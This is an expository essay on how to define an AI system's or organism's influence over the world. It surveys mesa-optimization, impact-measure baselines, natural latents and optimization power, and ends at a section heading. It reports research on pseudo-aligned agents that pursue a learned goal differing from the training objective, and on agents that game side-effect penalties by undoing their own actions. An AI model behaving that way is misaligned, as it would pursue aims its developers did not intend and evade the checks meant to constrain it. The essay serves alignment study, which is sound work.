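# Defining influence over the real world, and whether it reduces to evolutionary fitness

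## The question and where it comes from

Influence over the real world measures how much a small thing, such as an organism or a trained AI model, changes large features of the future. Evolutionary fitness measures how well equipped an organism is to reproduce. Both come up in debates about what happens when selection, biological or artificial, produces something with its own aims. Whether influence reduces to fitness is an open question.

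Two examples show the difference between influence and fitness. In the first, a world has always held only identical rabbits and always will. The rabbits are fit, in the sense that they keep reproducing, but nothing ever changes, and a theory of evolution would only have to explain the presence of rabbits. In the second, a world is covered in grass and has one pair of rabbits. Some years later there are rabbits everywhere and much less grass. Without the pair, the world would still be mostly grass.

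The contrast comes from an informal online essay whose author was trying to understand an idea from AI safety research, the mesa-optimizer.

### Objectives inside and outside a trained system

Programmers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They choose an objective, such as the score in a game, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's numerical parameters until it scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows if the trained system is itself an optimizer, by which they mean a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that rate highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Good results are not enough to qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed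 it did the searching.

A training algorithm is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches through possible parameter settings. The network it produces generally is not, but it could be if it planned by predicting the outcomes of several courses of action and picking the one that rates best. Hubinger and colleagues would then call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer (they give *mesa* as the Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*). The base objective is the criterion the training algorithm uses to choose between systems, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to choose between its own outputs.

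Programmers specify only the base objective, so the mesa-objective can differ from it. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the door-seeker still reaches a door, while the other agent navigates just as competently to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the red-seeking agent pseudo-aligned. Once training has stopped, the base objective no longer affects what either agent does.

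Why would training produce a search process at all, when a set of fixed habits might do? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. A task comes in N varieties, each of which needs its own policy, and the base optimizer has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It can spend f(x) of them on building a system that applies x bits of its own to whichever variety it meets. It must spread the remainder over all N varieties. The optimization that reaches each variety is then

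(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x. With five varieties, fixed habits do best, since x = 0 gives each variety 200 bits. With a hundred varieties, fixed habits give each one only 10 bits, while putting everything into search gives each one 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. It supports only the claim that building something that searches tends to be more useful as the environment becomes more varied.

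Mesa-optimization was still theoretical in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues expected it mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) say they have found a case in a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error. They identified 59 channels in the network's memory that hold its planned moves. Erasing the information these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the planning channels. Training penalized the network 0.1 for every step, but its internal ranking of paths did not take length into account. It tended to take short paths because their plans joined up first.

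This is a harmless gap between the training reward and what the network computes. Whether the network meets the 2019 definition is arguable, because the definition requires an explicit objective and Taufeeque and colleagues point to a pattern of activity that resembles one in some respects but not others. They also consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

### Humans as the standard example

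People writing about mesa-optimizers have relied on biological examples because there are so few artificial ones. An older name for mesa-optimizers, "optimization daemons", came from discussions about humans and evolution, and Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace it partly because of its human-like associations.

They kept the example anyway. They describe evolution as the base optimizer and its objective as roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the reproduction of relatives as well as an organism's own. Plants carry out rules that selection has tuned, whereas human brains search for ways to reach goals, so people can do things with no precedent in evolutionary history, such as building computers. Human goals also differ from evolution's. People rarely care how common their gene variants are in the population, and some decide not to have children. *Deep Learning for Physicists*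 (2026) still uses the example to introduce the same problem, naming pleasure, love and curiosity as objectives that humans act on.

Hubinger and colleagues warn in a footnote that the real situation with evolution is more complicated, and that they do not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny. They offer it only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". If humans do search for things other than fitness, they are an example of a selection process producing a mesa-optimizer with a different objective. This example does not show how likely machine learning is to do the same, and Hubinger and colleagues describe a relevant difference. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, and they suggest that this bottleneck favours compact, general methods such as search. Deep learning sets a network's parameters directly, without the bottleneck.

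### What biologists mean by fitness

In everyday speech a fit animal is a strong or healthy one, but in biology fitness concerns reproduction. Strength and long life add to it only so far as they lead to descendants. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* retells a fable that the biologist Michael Menaker used in an introductory class. A strong lion dominates his pride and lives to old age, but he is sterile, so his fitness is zero. A weaker lion who mates in secret passes on his genes, even if he dies young.

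Philosophers of biology widely treat an individual's fitness as a disposition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry. If fitness were instead the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, the claim that the fittest organisms leave the most offspring would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Just as a fragile glass may never break, an organism well disposed to reproduce may have bad luck and leave no offspring.

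Even then, no simple count of expected offspring works in every case. A bird that hatches too many chicks may divide the food so thinly that they all die, when a smaller brood would have lived. Variation from year to year also matters. Suppose each member of one lineage leaves two offspring every year, and each member of another leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two a year, but after two years the newest generation of the steady lineage is four times the size of the original, while that of the variable lineage is only three times the size. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as a serious difficulty for any single definition of fitness, because the list of factors that can matter may be endless.

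Biologists also differ over what to compare. Absolute fitness is how fast a type multiplies, while relative fitness concerns its share of the population. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* explains that the standard models of population genetics track the proportion of the next generation that descends from each type. A type can therefore grow in number while its share shrinks, if another type grows faster.

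In the world of identical rabbits, every rabbit may do well in absolute terms, but none has an advantage over another. If a single rabbit that reproduces faster is added and passes on its advantage, its descendants will probably displace most of the others within a few years. So fitness does explain change when types differ in fitness. The static world is evidence only against the simpler idea that being fit means persisting.

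### The proposal to measure influence

The essay draws a broader lesson from the rabbits. If the interesting part of evolution is how things change, one could measure the change directly by comparing the future with a pattern to the future without it. A pattern is a small configuration of the world, such as an organism or a trained model. It is influential if some large, obvious feature of the world is much more likely in one future than in the other.

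In the author's view, humans score very high on this measure. Had they not appeared when they did, highly intelligent life might have arisen on Earth much later or not at all, and there would be no cities today. Their influence does not depend on whether they strayed from the fitness that selection favored, as the familiar story says. How badly they do by that standard is disputed. The author concluded that researchers could take the evolution analogy seriously after all, as a case in which a search process produced something small that went on to transform its surroundings. Applied to AI, the analogy raises the question of whether research is likely to produce something comparably influential. The author set aside, as a complication, whether that influence would serve its creators' aims.

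On this account, a neural network in training exists in two settings at once. One is the space of possible parameter values, through which the training algorithm moves it. The other is the ordinary world, where the network is a file on a computer and people may write papers about it, build products on it or forget it. The author called the two settings compatible to the degree that success in the first goes with influence in the second.

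A high score for humans does not by itself repair the analogy, because the route from DNA to a brain is still just as unlike the training of a network. The new measure is also about effects, while a mesa-objective is part of a system's internal workings. A thing can have large effects with no search inside it, as an invasive plant does when it overruns a field. So from the fact that a model has changed the world a great deal, we can't infer what, if anything, it was searching for.

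One early reader of the essay doubted that it needed a new concept, since defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments might already suffice. The author replied that this definition depends on what a system would achieve if it had different goals, and on how much weight each possible environment gets, while influence concerns the world we live in. That makes influence more relevant, but no easier to measure, because nobody observes the future without the pattern either.

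### The questions left open

The author described the proposal as speculative and full of gaps, and ended with questions instead of results:

1. How should one define influence? Comparing futures with and without a pattern is a sketch. It does not settle, for instance, what the world without the pattern contains in its place.
2. Can anyone define "small" and "large" so that influence is not trivial? Every pattern makes a difference to something, if only to whether that pattern exists. If any detail could count as a large feature, everything would be influential.
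3. Should influence reduce to fitness under suitable assumptions? In the grassy world the two rise together, since the rabbits change the landscape by multiplying.
4. How should one define compatibility between a training environment and the real world?
5. Can anyone derive results from such definitions, such as a demonstration that some kind of training will produce a highly influential system?

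The three competing definitions of influence are the difference that a small thing makes to a large feature of the world, success in steering the world toward an outcome, and the range of outcomes an agent could bring about. Reducing influence to fitness is most plausible when the feature of interest is how common a type becomes. The argument against the reduction is that some things change the world without leaving more copies of themselves. The choice of definition affects how much we can learn about a system's mesa-objective from its training score or a record of its effects.

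## Influence as the difference a small thing makes to a large feature

The essay that proposed influence also sketched a formal definition, which puts the comparison of futures with and without a pattern into mathematical terms.

### The formal definition

The definition starts with a universe that has three parts. T is a set of times. Ω is the set of all configurations the universe could have at one time, each specified in full detail. The update rule f takes the configuration at one time and assigns a probability to every configuration at the next. In a deterministic universe, f always assigns probability 1 to a single configuration.

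An environment, written μₜ, assigns a probability to each configuration in Ω at time t. These probabilities can express ignorance as well as chance. Someone who knows that an island exists but not how fertile it is will assign some probability to configurations with good soil and some to configurations with bad soil. Applying f to μₜ once gives the probabilities at the next time, and applying it t′ − t times gives the probabilities at a later time t′.

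A pattern is a function u that equals 1 if a configuration contains the organism or model in question, and 0 otherwise. A feature is a function v of the same form. The essay requires u to depend on only a small part of the configuration and v to concern something big and obvious.

To find the influence of u on v, keep only those configurations in μₜ that contain the pattern, and scale up their probabilities so that they sum to 1. Run the result forward to t′ and note the probability of v. Then do the same with the configurations that lack the pattern. Influence is the gap between the two results:

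P(v at t′ | u at t) − P(v at t′ | no u at t)

A pattern is influential if this gap is large, in either direction, for at least one feature. In the grassy world, u is the presence of a pair of rabbits, and v could be "grass covers most of the land". The gap is close to zero the next morning, because two rabbits eat very little, but strongly negative some years later. How much influence a pattern has therefore depends on the feature and on both times.

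### Conditioning and intervention

Statisticians call this way of selecting cases conditioning. It is the right method for predicting what to expect once we learn that a pattern is present. But patterns rarely appear at random. Rabbits live where there is food, so their presence on an island is also evidence about its soil.

Suppose that rabbits and grass are distributed over a large number of islands as follows:

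| Soil | Share of all islands | Share of these with rabbits | Chance that grass survives with rabbits | Chance that grass survives without rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile | 50% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Barren | 50% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Here, rabbits harm the grass on fertile islands and make no difference on barren ones. But 80% of the islands with rabbits are fertile, so grass survives on them with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Only 20% of the islands without rabbits are fertile, so grass survives on those with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Because the essay's formula conditions on whether rabbits are present, it gives them an influence of 0.42 − 0.26 = +0.16 on the survival of grass, even though they never help it.

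Now suppose someone puts rabbits on every island, or clears them all away, without touching the soil. With rabbits on every island, grass survives with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. Without rabbits, it survives with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. The influence of the rabbits is the difference, 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction, the do-operator. P(v | u) is the probability of v in cases where u happens to hold. P(v | do(u)) is the probability of v if someone makes u hold and leaves everything else as it was. Writing s for the soil, the two calculations are

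P(v | u) = Σₛ P(v | u, s) × P(s | u)

P(v | do(u)) = Σₛ P(v | u, s) × P(s)

Only the last term differs. Conditioning weights each kind of soil by how common it is among islands with rabbits, while intervention weights it by how common it is among all islands. The intervention formula is correct in this example because soil is the only thing that affects both where rabbits live and whether grass survives. If rainfall also affected both, s would have to include rainfall.

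The essay's definition needs only a small change. Instead of sorting the configurations in μₜ into those with the pattern and those without, one can edit them. One operation inserts the pattern into every configuration, another removes it, and the update rule runs both edited environments forward. A configuration records everything about the world at time t, including the soil, so an edit that touches only the pattern holds the rest fixed. Influence is then

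P(v at t′ | do(u)) − P(v at t′ | do(no u))

Ecologists estimate a difference of this kind when they remove a species from a plot of land and watch what happens.

Editing also works when the pattern is certain to be present. Every configuration in μₜ then contains it, so conditioning on its absence would mean dividing by zero. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, met this difficulty when they tried to define what it means for an AI system to change the world very little. They suggested sending the system's start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system will almost certainly turn on, but there is now a definite, nonzero probability that it stays off. Because chance decides whether the signal gets through, the arrangement also resembles a randomized trial, so conditioning should give nearly the same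 answer as intervention. The same can't be assumed for rabbits, because chance doesn't decide which islands have them. Armstrong and Levinstein used ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, and noted that counterfactual suppositions might be better for someone interested in causal consequences.

### What stands in the pattern's place

A pattern's measured influence depends on what replaces it when it is removed. If someone takes a rabbit off a crowded island, another will soon eat the same grass, so the first rabbit's influence is close to zero. For a trained model, the replacement could be an empty file, the same network before training, or the model its developer would have released instead. The choice changes the figure, because a comparison with an empty file measures the effect of having any model at all, rather than the effect of having this one instead of the developer's alternative.

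Influence is harder to measure when something else would have had the same effect. Suppose two pairs of rabbits land on a fertile island, and either pair alone is enough to reduce the chance that the grass survives from 0.9 to 0.5. Removing one pair changes nothing, because the other pair is still there. Each pair therefore has an influence of zero, although together they have an influence of −0.4. One could instead compare the futures with and without one pair while leaving the other pair out of both. This gives each pair an influence of −0.4, and the two figures add up to twice the actual effect. Splitting the effect evenly gives each pair −0.2, but no single removal would produce that change. The cleanest solution is to treat both pairs as one pattern, but this requires deciding what to include in a pattern.

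The substitute may also come later. If a second pair would have swum ashore after ten years, the first pair's influence lasts about ten years. Armstrong and Levinstein mention a version of this problem in a footnote. If the start signal failed, the builders would probably try again, so the world without the system would soon contain it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing the system to ignore such later attempts. The comparison is then more informative about the system, but it compares the actual world with one that would not have occurred.

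Researchers who study impact measures have examined baselines in more detail. They want to penalize an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires, and they need to know what to compare the changed world with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines on agents in small grid worlds:

- the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began;
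- inaction, meaning the world as it would now be if the agent had never done anything;
- stepwise inaction, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent only had to reach a goal square. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the person eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone. The starting state is also the wrong baseline for influence, because using it would attribute every change since a pattern appeared to that pattern.

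In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise have carried it over the end and broken it. Under the inaction baseline, several penalties led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which returned the world to the course it would have taken anyway. Stepwise inaction prevented this because it compares each action only once. Krakovna and colleagues count the behavior under the inaction baseline as a failure, which it is for a safety measure. But the result is correct as a measurement of influence, because the vase ends up broken with or without the agent, so the agent has made no lasting difference to it. The inaction baseline is therefore better for measuring the influence of a whole pattern, while the stepwise baseline suits questions about a single action.

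Stepwise inaction also misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the damage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by running both worlds forward with no further action and comparing them at every step. But doing nothing can be harmful. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so if it spills coffee over its seats while driving, inaction would not have avoided the damage. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people sometimes want offsetting, as when a robot opens a door to fetch the groceries and closes it again. They suggest comparing plans over a limited period, which allows short-term offsetting but misses any later effects.

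Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence on people relative to an inaction baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had always done nothing. The system influences those preferences if its behavior gives them a different probability distribution over time than the baseline does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, after which he wants to see more of them, or do nothing, after which his original preferences return. If Bob starts with his original preferences and the system does nothing, they never change. A system that keeps showing him conspiracy theories therefore influences him, whether or not he later approves.

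This definition fixes the feature in advance by counting only preferences. But it has no threshold, so changing the probabilities by one in a million counts as influence, just as a complete conversion does. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to specify in practice, and argue that people should be more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to specify.

An idle system also differs from an absent one, because it takes up space and electricity, and people may react to it. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing their system in a box so that people can't see whether it is on and any visible effect comes from its decisions. Inaction makes little sense as a baseline for rabbits and plants. A rabbit that does nothing soon dies, and the presence of a dead rabbit is different from the absence of a rabbit. The absence of the pattern is a more general baseline,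 as long as one specifies what replaces the pattern.

### Why influence is trivial if anything can be a feature

Even with a perfect baseline, the definition fails if every property of the world qualifies as a feature. Let p be the probability distribution over configurations at t′ with the pattern, and q the distribution without it. Suppose that any set A of configurations can serve as a feature, which holds whenever the world is in A. The largest gap is then

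max over A of |p(A) − q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(ω) − q(ω)|

where the sum runs over all configurations ω. Mathematicians call this the total variation distance between p and q. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no configuration in common.

To prove this, let A* be the set of all configurations that are more probable with the pattern than without it. Removing configurations from A* or adding others cannot increase p(A*) − q(A*), so no set has a larger difference. Because p and q each sum to 1, the positive and negative differences have the same total size, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. This is therefore the largest value of p(A) − q(A), and q(A) − p(A) cannot exceed it for any set A.

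Suppose the universe is deterministic and reversible, meaning that no two configurations lead to the same next one. At time t, the edited environments have no configurations in common, since one contains the pattern in every configuration and the other in none. Because the universe is reversible, they have none in common at any later time either. Let A be the set of all configurations at t′ that descend from a configuration with the pattern. A has probability 1 with the pattern and probability 0 without it. The influence is therefore 1 for every pattern and every later time, so a speck of dust scores as high as the human species.

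Armstrong and Levinstein say the fundamental challenge for their approach is that everything anyone does or fails to do has some effect on all possible futures. A world described in full detail either contains the running AI system or does not, so it has probability 0 either if the system is run or if it isn't. They point out that this makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, infinite.

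The opposite happens in a universe that loses all trace of its starting state. Suppose that at each step there is a 10% chance that the world jumps to a configuration drawn from one fixed distribution, whatever its previous state. The two futures can differ only until the first jump, so the total variation distance between them after n steps is at most 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.35 after ten steps and about 0.005 after fifty. The influence of every pattern on every feature, including large ones, therefore goes to zero.

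Between the two extremes, the unrestricted measure does distinguish between patterns, but not helpfully, because it counts any surviving trace, however slight. The Game of Life, a grid of cells in which people have asked whether a small pattern could control a large region, is deterministic but not reversible. A single live cell on an empty grid has an influence of 0, because it dies at the next step and leaves the grid as if it had never existed. A glider, a shape of five live cells that moves across the grid, has an influence of 1 forever on an infinite empty grid, because it never disappears.

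### Chaotic effects and the observer's knowledge

Even if only changes to large features count as influence, small acts can still qualify, because chaotic processes amplify small differences. Naiff and Goel describe how lifting a finger could alter the weather, which could delay a conception by seconds, so that a child with different genes is born and history takes another course. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI system that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason Alice wins instead of Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast should not count as high-impact, because many minor things could have swung such an election.

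Defining influence in terms of probability handles most such cases. Suppose apricots would turn a win for Bob into a win for Alice in 1% of the configurations compatible with what anyone knows, and do the reverse in another 1%. If all the configurations are equally likely, Alice has the same probability of winning with either breakfast, so the choice of breakfast has zero influence.

But this result depends on the uncertainty in μₜ. For an observer who knew the exact configuration of a deterministic world, the breakfast would either decide the election or make no difference to it. So two people who agree about the laws of nature and about what removing the pattern means can still give different figures for its influence if they know different things. Naiff and Goel observe that most people who talk about side effects mean effects that someone could have predicted to some degree. The definition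 should therefore include some limit on the observer's knowledge.

### Choosing the features in advance

The simplest repair is to choose a short list of features and ignore everything else. If the list contains only the survival of grass, the influence of the rabbits in the earlier example is −0.20, and that of a speck of dust is practically zero. Carroll and colleagues do something similar when they consider only a person's preferences.

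Armstrong and Levinstein take the idea much further in a proposal they call "twenty billion questions". They would describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would group together worlds that match on all of these quantities and treat them as the same. The AI system's impact is the largest difference that switching it on makes to the probability of any such group.

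The list needs many quantities so that a powerful system can't transform the world without disturbing some of them. It can't include the system's own electricity consumption, because that directly shows whether the system is on, but it can include the surrounding county's consumption if the system's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

This formula can also understate influence when the list is long. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be in any of a million groups with the system, and in any of a million different groups without it. The two futures have nothing in common, yet no group's probability differs by more than one in a million. Adding up the differences, as total variation distance does, gives the correct answer of 1. But as the list divides the world more finely, this sum approaches the unrestricted measure, which also gives dust a score of 1. Armstrong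 and Levinstein offer their formula as one option among several.

When features vary by degree, their units matter. Naiff and Goel write the approach as a list of numerical features and take the expected value of the largest difference between the actual list and the baseline. Whether a change of one degree in temperature outweighs a change of a thousand in population then depends on the scale chosen for each. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider replacing physical quantities with a large set of utility functions, meant to cover everything that people might care about. A system then has a low impact if it hardly changes the expected value of any of them.

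A fixed list makes influence well defined and often measurable. But whoever writes the list decides the result, and any effect they did not think of is not counted.

### Grouping configurations by physical detail

Coarse-graining is more systematic. It divides Ω into cells and treats all configurations in the same cell as equivalent, just as describing a gas by its pressure and temperature ignores the positions of its molecules. A feature is then any set of whole cells. Merging cells cannot increase the largest possible gap. If all of Ω is one cell, nothing has any influence, and if every configuration has its own cell, the result is the trivial measure again.

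The same division of world states into cells could define both "small" and "large". A pattern is small if adding it leaves the world in the same cell at time t, and influential if adding it changes the probabilities of the cells at t′. For example, the cells might differ only in the grass cover of each square kilometer, to the nearest 10%. Two newly landed rabbits usually don't change the cell, but after some years they and their descendants greatly change the grass cover. A speck of dust makes no predictable difference at either time. On this account, influence measures how far the world amplifies something that was at first too small to change the cell. The full total variation distance can't measure this amplification, because it starts at 1 and cannot rise.

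Coarse influence can also stay at zero for a long time and then rise. Seeds may lie dormant in the soil for decades before they sprout and cover a hillside, so measuring zero influence at one time does not rule out influence later.

The result still depends on how the cells are chosen, and Naiff and Goel argue against choosing them by physical size, even though that looks objective. Suppose an AI system's actions leave the Earth very slightly unbalanced, and within a billion years the planets' orbits are noticeably different as a result. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that any useful measure has to specify what matters to people.

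This objection is decisive against a safety measure. It is weaker against a purely descriptive measure, because moving planets is a large effect whether or not anyone minds. But a measure based on mass would rank a predictable nudge to the Earth above all the cities in the world, which were the essay's example of human influence. Coarse-graining by size therefore gives an objective scale, but not the one intended in the essay. People still have to choose the level of detail, the quantities to record and the time at which to compare them.

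### Keeping only what survives at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has looked for a way to derive the features from the structure of the world. He proposes that most of the detail in one place makes no difference to anything far away, and that people tend to have concepts for the little information that does get through.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this idea precise. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a variable Λ that summarizes something about them. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

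- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any reasonably large region gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. If you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from the positions and speeds of those in a distant region, so temperature also mediates.

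Natural latents are unique, apart from relabeling. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, it accounts for all the information they share. A redundant variable can be read off either part, so it consists of shared information, and Λ must determine it. Natural latents are both mediating and redundant, so any two over the same parts determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often will nearly always be the same in both batches. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. It follows that the coin's bias determines the more frequent side to within about 0.12 bits.

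This uniqueness makes natural latents an attractive source of features. Two observers who make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world will find equivalent natural latents, if any exist, even if their tastes and theories differ.

To apply the idea to influence, let X₁ be the configuration at time t and X₂ the configuration at t′. Wentworth and Lorell describe a random process in which one component of the configuration almost certainly stays the same over a long period, while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The conserved component is then approximately a natural latent between X₁ and X₂.

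In the exact case, this leads to a simple formula for influence. By mediation, two starting configurations with the same Λ have the same distribution of futures. By redundancy, two starting configurations with different values of Λ have futures that never coincide. The total variation distance between the futures with and without a pattern is therefore equal to the total variation distance between the values of Λ with and without it. Only a pattern that changes Λ has any influence at t′. (The argument covers only edited configurations that the original environment treated as possible.)

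On a hypothetical island, rabbits stay for centuries once established, although their numbers and positions keep changing. Over decades, Λ is whether the island has rabbits. A breeding pair that lands on the empty island and establishes itself has an influence of 1. A pair that lands when the island is already full of rabbits has an influence of 0, because no difference they make outlasts the mixing. These are the values one would want a measure of influence to give.

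But both trivial cases still arise. In a deterministic and reversible universe, the start and the end determine each other completely, so the natural latent is the entire configuration and every pattern scores 1. Every pattern scores 0 if the universe keeps no information about its past, because the start and the end are then independent and Λ is a constant. The method picks out interesting features only in a world, or a coarse description of one, that keeps some information about its past and loses the rest.

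A lasting feature also need not be large. The number of molecules in a sealed container never changes, so one extra molecule permanently alters a conserved quantity and has an influence of 1. This problem disappears if X₁ and X₂ are separate regions of the gas at the same time. An observer can't work out the exact number of molecules in the whole container from either region, but can work out the temperature from either one, and a single molecule hardly affects the temperature. Separation in space therefore fits the essay's phrase "big and obvious" better, because it selects features that an observer could detect in many different places, just as someone could tell from almost any field that rabbits had overrun an island.

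Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier proposed a way to measure the degree of this kind of redundancy. An ideal reasoner receives randomly chosen facts about the world, say, fifty years after an AI system may have been switched on, and must work out whether it was. The measure is the share of all the facts that the reasoner needs before one answer is expected to fit them ten times better than the other. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that the ratio of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A system that reorganized the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record would be almost undetectable.

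Natural latents also require choices. Wentworth and Lorell assume that observers already agree on how to divide the world into parts, and the gas example shows how much depends on that. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the number of parts. It is weak if 1,000 die rolls are treated as separate parts, and much stronger if they are grouped into two batches of 500. Someone must also choose how long the information has to last and how much error is acceptable.

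Some divisions have no exact natural latent. Suppose two coins match 90% of the time. Neither coin's result determines the other's, so the only variable that each determines exactly on its own is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why they usually match. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent given some variable that each part determines exactly. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

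Where natural latents exist, they could supply a list of features that does not depend on anyone's taste, but they do not rank those features. The orbits of the planets and the survival of the human species both leave evidence in many places, and the theory gives no reason to call a change in one larger than a change in the other.

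## Influence as steering toward an outcome

If influence is the difference a thing makes, the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs had a great deal of it, because the Earth would look very different today if it had missed. On a stricter view, only steering the world toward an outcome should count as influence. The asteroid would then have had none, because it followed its path until it hit the Earth.

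### The case for counting only directed change

A visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict where the car will end up, even though she can't predict a single turn. If roadworks block one street, her friend will take another. By contrast, you can only predict where an asteroid will land by calculating its path, and a small push early on is enough to make it miss.

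This difference matters to anyone who wants to predict or prevent an effect. Deflecting an asteroid once prevents its impact for good, but something that steers may find another route to the same result. Knowing what it is steering toward also lets an observer predict what it will do in situations it has never met. The size of a past change doesn't help with this. Such predictions are the best reason to measure directed influence in a trained AI system, which people will use in situations that differ from its training.

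In *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, the alignment researcher Alex Flint explains why a bomb would not count as an optimizing system. Its set of possible outcomes is not small compared with the set of situations it starts from, which he calls the basin of attraction. A bomb turns a building into rubble, but rubble can lie in an enormous number of arrangements. By the same reasoning, an asteroid does not count, but Flint says an AI that systematically dismantled things would.

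This criterion does not require a mind. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so it reaches a small target from many starting points.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how well something steers. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were steering. The optimization power of reaching outcome x is

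OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely by default. Two of them are at least as good as the second best, so the probability of doing at least that well is 2/8 and the second-best outcome scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. If an action could have several results, we can average their scores, weighted by probability.

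Each extra bit halves the chance that luck alone would do as well. Bits distinguish between very improbable successes better than a difference in probability does. Suppose a pattern guarantees an outcome that had a one-in-a-million chance by default. The difference in probability is 0.999999, and the optimization power is about 20 bits. If the default chance was one in a trillion, the difference is still almost exactly 1, but the optimization power is about 40 bits. Optimization power measures how hard a target is to hit by luck, regardless of how much hitting it changes the world, so something that aimed at human extinction and raised the probability of it from 50% to 100% would score only one bit.

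The score depends heavily on how we rank outcomes. An asteroid strike scores very highly if we rank them by how closely they match the crater it left. Yudkowsky raises the same problem with 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string of heads and tails. How do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? If it ranks first among the 2³⁰ possible strings, it scores 30 bits.

He answers that a goal belongs in the explanation only if stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what happens. Specifying this string as a goal takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips, so the description gets no shorter. There must also be no better explanation that leaves out the goal. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without attributing a goal to it. The asteroid fails this test because its mass and velocity already predict the crater.

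One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a high score can be evidence that no optimizer is present. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising by luck, but an optimizer would not have produced it. To judge whether something is steering, we need to know how probable the outcome is with an optimizer and without one.

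Another reader asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. The overlap is not a problem for a measure of influence, because a rich person who buys a result has still changed the world in a chosen direction.

The default distribution is a harder problem because it is itself a baseline. The visitor in the car can't use her own expectations, since she already expects to reach the airport. She has to imagine a car that turns at random, with the same streets and traffic but without the driver's purpose. To do that, she must already know that the driver is steering. Optimization power is therefore more useful for confirming that something steers than for finding it.

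### Why degrees of preference are hard to add

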